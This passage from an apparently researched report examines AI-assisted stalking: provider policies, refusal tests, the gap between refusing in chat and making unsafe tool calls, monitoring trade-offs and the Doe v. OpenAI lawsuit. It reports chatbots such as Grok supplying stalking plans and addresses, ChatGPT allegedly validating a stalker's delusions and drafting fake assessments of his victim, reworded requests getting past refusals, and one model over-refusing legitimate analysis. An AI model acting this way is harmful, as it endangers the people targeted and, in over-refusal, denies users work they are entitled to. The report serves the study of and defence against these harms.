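Press coverage can also make AI-assisted stalking seem more common than it is. A story about a stalker will attract more readers if it features ChatGPT than if it features a telephone, even when the stalker did more harm by telephone. Defendants may prefer to blame a chatbot, and people suing an AI company need to show that its product contributed to the harm. The same few cases also appear in many articles, which makes them seem more numerous. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement,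 the cases missing from the record probably outnumber the exaggerated ones, because so little stalking of any kind reaches the police or the press.

Nobody seems to be keeping a complete list of cases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, created its entry for Dadig on 30 May 2026, six months after his indictment and two months after his guilty plea (*Incident 1506*, 2026). In November, Matias (2026) wrote on social media that he expected agents to make both deliberate and unintended harassment more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

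Victim surveys don't yet fill the gap. The list of twelve behaviours in the 2019 American survey doesn't mention AI, and the newer surveys described earlier have produced no published estimate of how many stalkers used it. Adding a question about AI would help measure uses that a victim can see, such as a fake sexual image or a chatbot that uses her name. It would help much less with agents, because Dana could tell an interviewer that Rob had found her new office, but not whether he had looked for it himself or used an agent.

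## Do AI models refuse to help find or harass someone?

Most leading chatbots refuse when someone asks outright for a private person's home address or for help stalking an ex. They refuse less reliably when the request sounds ordinary or comes late in a long conversation. A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry out a very similar one when it has tools.

### What the companies' rules prohibit

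Providers publish rules for their users and can suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks them. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
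|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | Does not name it | Does not name it | Does not name it | Bans it by name |
| Tracking | Bans it without consent, including of online activity | Bans monitoring private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bans it without consent | Does not name it |
| Doxing | Bans it by name, if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | Does not name it, but bans distributing private information without authorisation | Does not name it, but bans violating privacy rights | Bans it by name |
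| Identifying faces | Bans facial recognition that tracks people without consent | Bans face databases without consent and live identification in public | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent | Does not name it |
| Harassment | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it | Does not name it, but bans "abusive activity" |

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed, but some depend on the user's motive. Compiling a dossier or unmasking an anonymous account breaks the doxing rule only if the user means to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person. A model that applies the rule therefore has to guess why the user is asking. The tracking rule depends on the target's consent. An agent that checked Dana's public posts every morning without her consent would break it even if Rob only wanted to know that she was well. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do.

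OpenAI's rules leave open what counts as "private or sensitive", so Dana's office address might not qualify if her employer publishes it. The rules on faces cover databases and live identification in public places, so a man who uploads one photo of a woman and asks who she is would break at most the general privacy rule. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also prohibits people who use ChatGPT agent from hiding AI's role in an interaction.

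Google last changed its rules in December 2024. They prohibit "generating or distributing content" that tracks people, wording that fits a chatbot's answer better than an agent's actions. Google may also make exceptions for educational or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. SpaceXSI's rules cover stalking, doxing and phishing in a single line and define none of them.

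A ban on stalking is of little use if the model can't recognise a violation. McGlynn and colleagues found that in March 2026 xAI already prohibited stalking and doxing, but had not publicly explained how Grok should detect and refuse such requests. Under its standing instructions, Grok was to assume good intent and refuse only when a user clearly intended a prohibited act. This approach is poorly suited to stalking, because a question about someone's routine or workplace may contain no sign of intent.

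OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to abuse or harass individuals gratuitously "unless explicitly instructed to do so". The exception applies only where it violates no other principle, but McGlynn and colleagues ask whether a user could invoke it through role play or creative writing.

Their interviews with people in the technology industry suggest two further weaknesses. One interviewee's company treated conversations with its chatbot as private and scanned them only for child sexual abuse material, so nobody there was looking for stalkers. Another said that abuse of women falls under several policy areas, each with its own specialists, and that the person responsible for the whole problem has to persuade all of them. These accounts come from two unnamed people, and practice differs between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both state that they monitor for violations.

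### The providers' own tests

OpenAI has long trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even when the address is already online. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports how well one agent followed the company's policies on personal data. The agent, deep research, searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds, so it could easily compile a file on somebody. It scored 96 per cent on 55 handwritten prompts and 98 per cent on 200 synthetic ones. A version labelled "rails free", presumably without the added protections, scored 69 and 78 per cent. If these are simple pass rates, the protections cut failures from about 61 to about six.

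OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that can also operate a browser and send emails. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent should not look up or infer personal data that people strongly expect to remain private. The company tested it on privacy-invasive tasks, then on longer, deliberately harder conversations that resembled real use. The table includes a result from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* for comparison.

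| Test | Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-invasive tasks | ChatGPT agent | 98.5% |
| Personal data, harder conversations | ChatGPT agent | 93.2% |
| Personal data, harder conversations | o3 | 92.5% |
| Threatening harassment, standard test | o3 | 99% |
| Threatening harassment, harder conversations | o3 | 67.2% |
| Threatening harassment, harder conversations | ChatGPT agent | 80.3% |

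Of the 11 categories in the harder set, both models did worst on threatening harassment. OpenAI built the set to expose failures, so ChatGPT agent would not necessarily help with a fifth of such requests in ordinary use. The conversations may also be harder for reasons other than their length. Still, o3 scored almost perfectly on the standard test and failed about a third of the time on the harder one, so a high score on the easier kind of test is weak evidence that a model would refuse a determined harasser.

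Even 98.5 per cent may protect people less than it seems to when an agent works unsupervised. If every attempt had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.985ⁿ.

This chance passes one half at 46 attempts, which an agent that runs every half hour would reach within a day. The true chance is likely to be much lower because real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a task in the morning will probably refuse the same task in the afternoon. A test that ran one task for a week would reveal more about stalking than a score for single attempts.

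Some protections in the same product had little to do with refusal. The agent's requests for confirmation guard against mistakes, but a stalker would approve the message. Watch Mode might have hindered Rob more. At launch, it paused the agent if the user became inactive while the agent was working in a sensitive place such as an email account, so Rob could not have left the agent writing to Dana from his inbox while he slept.

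OpenAI's claims for a newer model are encouraging but less specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when agents receive harmful requests, and in serious cases where the danger lies in the context rather than in an explicit request. Stalking calls for better judgement of context, but the overview's examples of agent misuse are violent attacks and fraud, so it is unclear how much the improvement would help someone like Dana. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in discussing alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to tests of refusal.

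Less evidence is available for Grok. McGlynn and colleagues found that xAI had published refusal rates for requests involving weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. They found no sign that it had tested whether Grok would help with stalking or doxing. xAI may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders could not then judge the results.

### What outsiders found

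Journalists at Futurism compared several companies' chatbots in December 2025. In the test of 33 names described earlier, Grok flatly declined only one request and often gave phone numbers and relatives' addresses that the journalists hadn't asked for (Harrison Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) responded by urging chatbot companies to stop fuelling this kind of doxing.

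The journalists then asked the chatbots how a stalker would pursue an ex. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok gave a plan in stages, from covert tracking to physical violence. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same request, and some suggested mental health care.

A real stalker is unlikely to describe himself as one, so the journalists also tried more natural requests. They told Grok they wanted to "surprise" a girl at school, and it drew up a plan for learning her schedule. The plan became more specific when they named a university and mentioned that she was an athlete. When they asked about meeting a professional athlete at his house, Grok declined to help with that but still gave them most of what a pursuer would need, describing the house and suggesting other places where they might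 run into him.

These tests are good evidence that Grok's safeguards were much weaker than its competitors' at the time. They don't measure how often each chatbot refuses, because Futurism chose the prompts informally and didn't report how many it gave the other chatbots. Grok may have improved since.

Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, had less reassuring results from other chatbots. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had answered questions about how to stalk someone unnoticed and how to post harmful material without being traced, and had sometimes volunteered further suggestions. She also said that some chatbots had better safeguards than others. The report's only source for Refuge's tests is this interview, which doesn't include the models' names or the number of attempts, so the results can't be compared directly with Futurism's.

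McGlynn and colleagues also cite a test by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, in which a chatbot refused a direct request for abusive messages but supplied examples when testers reworded it. The chatbot also gave steps for automating harassment on social media. People can get many models to comply after an initial refusal, and outside testers working with OpenAI sometimes got its deep research agent to do so.

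The companies' rules may be one reason there is so little outside evidence. OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its prohibited uses, while Anthropic and SpaceXSI forbid attempts to get around their safeguards without permission. These rules make it easier for the companies to act against abusers who claim to be researchers, but a charity that checks whether a chatbot would help a stalker could also lose its account.

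### Refusing in words and refusing in action

A chatbot refuses by writing that it won't help. An agent can also do harm through a tool call, such as one that runs a search or sends an email. Training a model to refuse in writing does not guarantee that it will withhold harmful tool calls.

*AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful agent tasks, included harassment as one of its 11 categories and found that leading models of the time complied surprisingly often. Later researchers have compared the same model with and without tools. For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a more pressuring or manipulative message to a model with tools.

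The researchers gave the model five tools in each field, such as one that changes a student's grade or sends a wire transfer. They then wrote 20 rules to automatically detect forbidden tool calls, such as those that requested protected data or lacked a required approval.

Their main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat.

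A model therefore can't score badly simply because it seldom refuses. The table gives the results for 384 harmful requests per model.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Divergence with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

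Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of those it had refused. Llama 3.1 refused just as often in chat but made fewer than half as many unsafe calls afterwards. A model's refusal rate in chat was thus a poor predictor of how it would act.

Command R's low figure seems to come mostly from how little it used tools. It used one for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests.

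Compared with neutral instructions, explicit safety reminders in the model's standing instructions reduced divergence from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3, but it was still 39 per cent for Qwen3, down from 63 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues examined the models' internal activity to find out why refusals failed to carry over. They found a signal related to refusing that differed between harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five models, this signal became weaker when tools were available. A weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

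But restoring the signal to its strength in chat prevented only 13 to 90 per cent of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation. Strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also blocked harmless tool use or degraded the model's output, so this is not yet a practical fix.

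One limit of the experiment is that the versions with tools asked for a particular tool by name, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. Another is that all five models were open-weight and none was close to the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products from OpenAI or Anthropic. The study does establish that whether a model refuses in chat can differ from whether it refuses to act, so each needs its own test.

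None of the requests concerned stalking, which might be harder to catch. An automatic rule that checks only the call itself could flag a wire transfer without an approval number, but a web search for Dana's name and profession looks the same whether Rob or a recruiter asked for it. The agents in the profiling studies described earlier refused some searches for people but carried out most.

### When a victim and a stalker ask for the same thing

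Suppose four people give a model the same man's name and ask, in the same words, where he lives now. One is his former wife, who fled from him and wants to know whether he has moved closer. Another is a process server, who delivers court papers and may be carrying her protection order. The third is a journalist checking a story, and the fourth is a stranger who has become obsessed with him. Even a highly skilled model cannot tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

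The provider could have the model refuse all four. OpenAI's rule on home addresses comes close to this for private people. A major advantage is that users gain nothing by lying about their purpose. Honest users lose the model's help, but the process server and the journalist usually have other ways to find an address. The former wife may not, though she could ask the police or a lawyer for help.

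A model that refuses to find home addresses but not workplaces can still help a stalker. Amy Boyer's killer bought her workplace address, and Rob needed only to find Dana's office. Broader refusals protect more people but can also block much legitimate work. Ko and colleagues tested this by instructing agents to protect privacy in the record-matching task described earlier, and the effect on legitimate work appeared to depend a lot on the model. When the request named a target, GPT-5's rate of successful identification fell from 85 to 2 per cent, while its score on the underlying task fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Claude 4.5's identification rate fell from 98 to 3 per cent, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it began to refuse legitimate analysis as well.

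Asking users why they want an address seems fairer, but the model can't check their answers. As an invented example, suppose ten of every 1,000 people who ask for an address are stalkers. If the question stopped half of the stalkers and wrongly turned away 5 per cent of everyone else, it would block five stalkers and about 50 honest users, while the other five stalkers would still get the addresses. Asking could still be worthwhile, because a wrong refusal may waste an honest user's afternoon, but a stalker who gets an address may kill the victim.

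The question might work better than it seems, because many pursuers don't think they are doing anything wrong. Rob might sincerely reply that he needs to see Dana in person because she has stopped answering his emails, and a model should be able to refuse based on that answer. The question would be much less useful against someone who expected it and had prepared a story.

A model could also withhold the address and still give general help. It could explain to the former wife how to get a protection order and plan for her safety, and tell the process server what courts allow when someone can't be found. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better both at answering unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals, so it may be possible to improve both at once. This does little for the journalist, who wanted only the address.

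General questions about stalking methods are harder to handle well. A woman who thinks her former partner is watching her needs to know what he might do, but the same answer could teach him a method he hadn't tried. Pickering raised this problem with McGlynn and colleagues, who think chatbots could often do better by directing people to support services or existing guidance. Refusing to discuss the subject would probably harm victims more than stalkers, because victims need an answer urgently and stalkers can look elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to explain how to recognise and stop surveillance without explaining how to set it up, though some information serves both purposes.

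When a chatbot refers a user to a support service, the service's staff take on some of the work. Pickering reported that chatbots had begun to recommend organisations such as Refuge more often, without matching the organisation to the user. Refuge's helpline received considerably more reports, many of them unsuitable, and its staff had to sort through them, which takes time away from urgent calls. Chatbot companies could reduce the burden by matching users to services more carefully. McGlynn and colleagues also point out that services would need more money to handle referrals.

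These drawbacks suggest different policies for different requests. For a private person's home address, refusing regardless of purpose seems best, because honest users have alternatives and a mistake can be fatal. For questions about what stalkers do, a careful answer is better than a refusal. Requests for a workplace or a daily routine are the hardest to judge, since recruiters and delivery companies ask about the same things every day.

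### One request at a time

Rob could pursue Dana for weeks without making any request that, taken alone, a model should refuse, so even a model that judged each request correctly would help with all of them.

A model can judge a request better if it uses what the user said earlier in the conversation. If Rob mentioned on Monday that Dana had told him to leave her alone, the model should treat his request on Thursday for a warm note to her differently. But long conversations can also weaken a model's judgement. Replika, a companion app, says one of its safety methods worked reasonably well in short contexts, and McGlynn and colleagues note that it makes no such claim for longer ones. They also cite a Rolling Stone report of screenshots in which ChatGPT affirmed a convicted stalker's delusions about his victims. ChatGPT had passed Futurism's blunt tests, but a user can spend months describing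 his feelings without needing to ask how to stalk someone.

The model loses even this evidence when Rob opens a new conversation without memory or splits the work between companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A provider may still be able to connect one account's conversations, but that requires monitoring rather than refusal. Another industry interviewee argued that testing before release can't anticipate every way people might use a model for gender-based violence, so companies need to invest heavily in monitoring after release.

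## Can rate limits and account monitoring catch someone who keeps going?

Rate limits do very little to stop someone who pursues one person, because finding and contacting a single victim takes few requests. Account monitoring has a better chance of catching him, since a provider can compare requests he made months apart. But few people who look somebody up are pursuers, so most automatic flags would be wrong, and the effectiveness of monitoring depends heavily on how the company's staff handle those flags.

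### Why limits on volume miss a pursuer

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. The provider's software counts the requests and refuses or delays any beyond the cap. The count resets to zero when the period ends.

Rate limits work well against someone who wants data on thousands of people. The table uses the maximum cost and time per profile that Chen and colleagues reported, $3 and 10 minutes. It also assumes 50 web searches per profile and a limit of 200 searches a day, which are both invented figures.

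| | One person | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $3 each | $3 | $30,000 |
| Time at 10 minutes each, one after another | 10 minutes | 69 days |
| Searches at 50 each | 50 | 500,000 |
| Time needed under the daily limit | Less than a day | 2,500 days |

The bulk collector would need almost seven years or a great many accounts. The pursuer would use a quarter of one day's allowance.

A much lower limit wouldn't help much, because it would only slow a stalker down, and stalkers usually have time. At ten searches a day, Rob would have his profile of Dana in five days instead of ten minutes, and the same limit would annoy anyone planning a holiday. Over ten weeks, 200 searches a day add up to 14,000. Even the hourly cap on ChatGPT's scheduled tasks allows 168 checks a week, and Rob could learn about Dana's new job from just one of them.

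Limits on outgoing messages are more useful against flooding. A low cap might have cut short the flood from Chris Boyd's agent. But most American stalking victims report ten or fewer incidents in total, so a cap of ten messages a day would allow many entire campaigns.

### Counting by the person searched for

A per-target limit caps how often an account can search for or contact the same person. Suppose a provider lets each account research the same private person on no more than three days a month. A recruiter who looked Dana up before an interview and again before making an offer would stay under the limit. Rob's agent, checking on her every morning, would be blocked on the fourth day. The bulk collector who looks up 10,000 people once each would also stay under it, so the provider would need a limit on each account's total requests as well.

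A per-target limit would catch repeated searches for the same person but not the first one. Amy Boyer's killer needed her workplace address only once. The limit would therefore help most when a victim's details are not online yet, because it would make it harder for an agent to keep checking until they appear.

A limit on searches about one person, counted across all accounts, would also be hard to build. The software would have to recognise that requests about Dana's full name, her username and "the new physio at the clinic on Mill Road" all concern the same woman, without confusing her with others who share her name. Thousands of people look up a senator every day for ordinary reasons, so the limit would probably have to exempt public figures, even though strangers stalk some of them. Some people also have good reasons to search for a private person repeatedly, such as a mother looking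 for her missing son or a victim checking whether her stalker is out of prison.

Counting lookups of each name across all accounts would catch a pursuer who uses several. But it could also let a stalker use up the limit for his own name, so that his victim could no longer look him up. It would be safer to count lookups by account and have a person review any account that reaches the limit, instead of blocking it automatically.

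To limit how often a user can look up the same person, a provider must keep a record of whom its users look up. Chat logs already contain much of this information, but it is scattered across conversations. A per-target counter would organise it by target, so anyone with access could see who had been searching for a given person. The same record would show that a woman had been looking for her violent ex-husband, or that a journalist was interested in a particular official.

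Employees could misuse that record, hackers could steal it and courts could order the company to hand it over. On 3 December 2026, a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to make public the ChatGPT logs of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, with only narrow redactions. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. The order shows that a company can't guarantee the privacy of what it stores, although a mass killer's logs are an extreme case. Providers could reduce the risk by storing names in scrambled form and deleting the counts after a month or so, but whoever held the key could still check whether a user had searched for a particular name.

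### From a flag to the police

Account monitoring usually begins with a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of prohibited use. If the classifier scores each of Rob's conversations separately, it can miss him, just as a model does when it judges one request at a time. It is much more likely to flag his account if it scores several months of conversations together.

The flag goes to a human reviewer, who reads some of the conversations and decides whether Rob has broken the rules. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, warn him or suspend his account. In serious cases the company may suspend the account before anyone has read the conversations. Rob can then appeal, ideally to a different reviewer. If the company thinks he is about to hurt Dana, it can also give his details to the police.

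Human review lets employees or contractors read private conversations, and some users object. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who are being stalked also confide in chatbots, so more monitoring would expose some of their conversations.

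### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use a product to look somebody up, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100,000, are pursuers. The classifier flags 90 per cent of the pursuers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That is 90,000 pursuers and 999,000 other people, so only about 8 per cent of the flags are correct.

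If the company suspended every flagged account, it would lock out 11 innocent people for each pursuer. Human review would greatly reduce that ratio. If reviewers upheld the flag for 80 per cent of flagged pursuers and 5 per cent of flagged innocent users, the company would suspend 72,000 pursuers and about 50,000 innocent users. About 59 per cent of the suspensions would be correct, so users would still need a way to appeal.

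At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,089,000 flags would take about 181,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time staff. A large AI company could afford that, but ten minutes may not be enough to understand months of conversation about a former girlfriend.

A second signal helps most when it is much more common among pursuers than among other people. Its effect is easiest to see with odds:

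new odds = old odds × (share of pursuers with the signal ÷ share of others with the signal).

Before any flag, the odds that a user is a pursuer are 1 to 999. The system flags 90 per cent of pursuers and 1 per cent of other users, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. If victims report 5 per cent of pursuers to the company, and people wrongly report 0.001 per cent of other users, a report on a flagged user multiplies the odds by another 5,000, to about 450 to 1. This assumes that reports and flags are independent within each group.

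| What the company acts on | Pursuers | Other users | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8% |
| Flag upheld by a reviewer | 72,000 | 49,950 | 59% |
| Flag and a victim's report | 4,500 | 10 | 99.8% |

Stalkers might also file reports, for example to get their victims' accounts closed. But even if wrong reports were ten times as common, about 98 per cent of the accounts with both signals would belong to pursuers.

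But the two signals together identify only 4,500 of the 100,000 pursuers. A victim can report a pursuer only if she knows he is using AI and which company makes it. So a company should treat a victim's report as urgent, but it can't rely on reports to find most pursuers.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The best-documented test of account monitoring comes from a lawsuit that an anonymous San Francisco woman filed against OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Most of the details come from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers wrote to persuade a court that OpenAI was at fault. She had not seen her former boyfriend's chat logs when she sued, so the complaint relies on documents he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to and from OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. The emails it quotes are therefore better evidence than its claims about what ChatGPT told him in private.

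The man was a 53-year-old entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, he allegedly became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and ChatGPT told him that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

ChatGPT allegedly wrote dozens of reports about Doe in the style of a psychological assessment. One gave the user an integrity score of 96 per cent and Doe 26 per cent. Another purportedly measured her on twelve dimensions of behaviour. Several named a clinical-sounding citation style that does not exist. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

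Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him that the deactivation had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access.

The flag was for weapons, not stalking, which may explain why the account was restored. Doe's lawyers cite a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a law blog post, suggests that the title refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. Several file names in a list he sent OpenAI fit that reading. A reviewer could have correctly concluded that he was not building a weapon and restored the account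 without considering whether he was harassing anyone. Only OpenAI's records could confirm this guess.

The complaint is also inconsistent about how much the reviewer could have seen. It says the account already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" at the time of the review. But its evidence for that title is a screenshot from about 25 September, which it also uses to argue that things got worse after OpenAI restored the account.

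OpenAI soon had more direct evidence of harassment. According to the complaint, the man emailed its Trust and Safety Team about losing his paid subscription and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The team treated this as a login problem and suggested that he send a screen recording. He answered that it was a matter of life or death and he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. The company restored his subscription.

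On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named the man, gave his email address, described him as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI's support desk replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information carefully. She says she heard nothing more, and the account stayed open.

The complaint alleges that over the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family. On 6 January 2026 he texted her asking who was going to kill her. Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility.

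If these allegations are true, OpenAI had a flag and a victim's report by November. Together they were weaker evidence than in the invented example, because the flag was for a different offence. But a reviewer could have checked her report in minutes by searching the account for her name. OpenAI seems to have lacked someone with the job of connecting the report to the earlier suspension and the authority to act on it. A better classifier would not have made much difference at that point.

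OpenAI would have had more evidence if the man had told an agent to send the reports to Doe's family. The company could see ChatGPT writing the reports, but he sent them from his own email account, which OpenAI couldn't see. With an agent, his ChatGPT account would also have contained the recipients' names and the time of each message.

### The court order and what followed

On 8 April 2026, the criminal court ordered the man's release and dismissed the charges because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to the mental health facility. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day. Two days later, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked for an emergency court order requiring OpenAI to keep him off its products, make sure he had not opened new accounts, and tell Doe if he tried to get back in. The order would also require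 OpenAI to give Doe his complete chat logs, and to warn the police and any other likely victims if it had reason to think him dangerous.

OpenAI agreed to suspend the ex-partner's account and take some steps against new ones, pending a full review. It rejected the other requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

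At the hearing, OpenAI argued that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, the 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a state ban on registered sex offenders using social media. The Volokh Conspiracy agrees that the order raises serious constitutional concerns, partly because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to respond. It adds that OpenAI was free to close the account on its own initiative. A company can therefore act on a victim's report much faster than a court, and with fewer legal obstacles.

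Dupré reports that one of Doe's lawyers said the man threatened her again after his release. The press does not seem to have covered the outcome of the 6 May hearing. The case is still unusual. Edelson PC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the firm's work, describes it as the first lawsuit over AI-facilitated stalking. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion in the same court that discusses eight lawsuits, five of them about deaths.

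### Warning the victim and calling the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That standard is better suited to a planned shooting than to stalking. A set of fake psychological reports can ruin a woman's life without suggesting that an attack on her is imminent. By the time Doe's former boyfriend was openly threatening her, he was making many of the threats by phone, where account monitoring couldn't detect them.

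The policy came under pressure after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. Victims' families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, but that the company's leaders overruled them, according to Edelson PC, which represents some of the families. The firm also says that OpenAI banned the account without telling the police and that the shooter opened a second one. Later in February, OpenAI promised to change its safety policies, according to a BBC report cited in Doe's application. But in April it still did not commit to warning other victims or working with the police in Doe's case, according to Edelson PC.

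OpenAI has since argued in court that it had no duty to warn anyone before another attack, the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument concerns only what the law requires, so it doesn't rule out voluntary warnings, but a victim can't currently count on getting one.

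A company has good reasons to be careful about warning possible victims. In the invented example, if it wrote to the person named in every flagged account, about 11 of every 12 letters would frighten somebody for no reason. To write to Dana, it would have to work out from Rob's chats who she was and how to reach her, a lookup she never agreed to. The company could be far more certain after a victim reported the stalking, but by then she would already know about it.

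Even so, a company could tell a victim things she does not know. Doe wanted to know whether the man was trying to return to ChatGPT and what he had been planning. The logs might also have contained the names of other people who had no idea he was interested in them. It seems reasonable for a company to answer someone who has sent a credible report, and to warn others when a reviewer finds a specific threat against them. It should not send warnings based only on an automatic flag.

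Reporting users to the police has a similar problem with false alarms, and a mistake can do more harm because officers may turn up at an innocent person's door. But the police can arrest a stalker, whereas someone who is only suspended can open another account or continue the harassment without an agent.

### What monitoring can't reach

Many pursuers could avoid some or all of these controls by running an agent themselves, depending on which parts they run. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, but it often sends its requests to a model hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. That company can still count the requests, scan them and close the account. It may not see the whole campaign, because the notes and schedule are on the owner's computer and the owner can switch models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

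If the pursuer runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, there is no provider to count his requests, review flags, or hear from Dana. If the model's maker later improves its refusals, the copy on his computer stays the same. Such models are already good enough for this to matter, since some were among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's tests.

The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so a pursuer would have to buy expensive equipment, rent a server or accept a weaker model. The server company could in principle respond to a complaint, but it may not know what its customer is running.

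For now, this gap probably matters less than it might seem. The known pursuers in this report mostly used ordinary consumer products, presumably because they were easy to use and already on their phones. When OpenAI cut off Doe's former boyfriend, he appealed and then argued with the company for days about his subscription. He could have switched to any of several other products, but he wanted his own account back, with its record of thousands of hours of conversation. Suspension can therefore deprive a pursuer of something he values even when he could easily replace the software.

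A technically skilled stalker who ran his own agent would depend much less on any one company, and such agents are becoming easier to set up. But the agent would still need outside services to find Dana's address and deliver its messages. Search engines, data brokers and email hosts can limit what it does without knowing which model it runs on.

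## Do restrictions on looking people up work?

Removal requests delete many of the records that reveal where someone lives, but rarely all of them, and a stalker may need only one. Keeping an address out of the records to begin with probably works better, though few people can arrange it. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these restrictions reduces stalking. The studies count deleted records, which is only an indirect measure of safety.

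### How an address reaches an agent

Suppose Dana buys a house in the United States. A county office records the deed with her name and new address, and in most counties anyone can read it. A data broker copies the county's records in bulk and combines hers with other data, such as a phone number from a marketing list. A people-search site, which may belong to the same company, publishes a page about her using this data, and a search engine indexes the page. When Rob asks his agent where Dana lives, the agent searches for her name and opens that page.

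Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, a 2024 evaluation of removal services, describes these pages as combining public records, commercial data and social media information. They can list a person's relatives and current and past addresses, and some sites charge a modest fee for the full profile.

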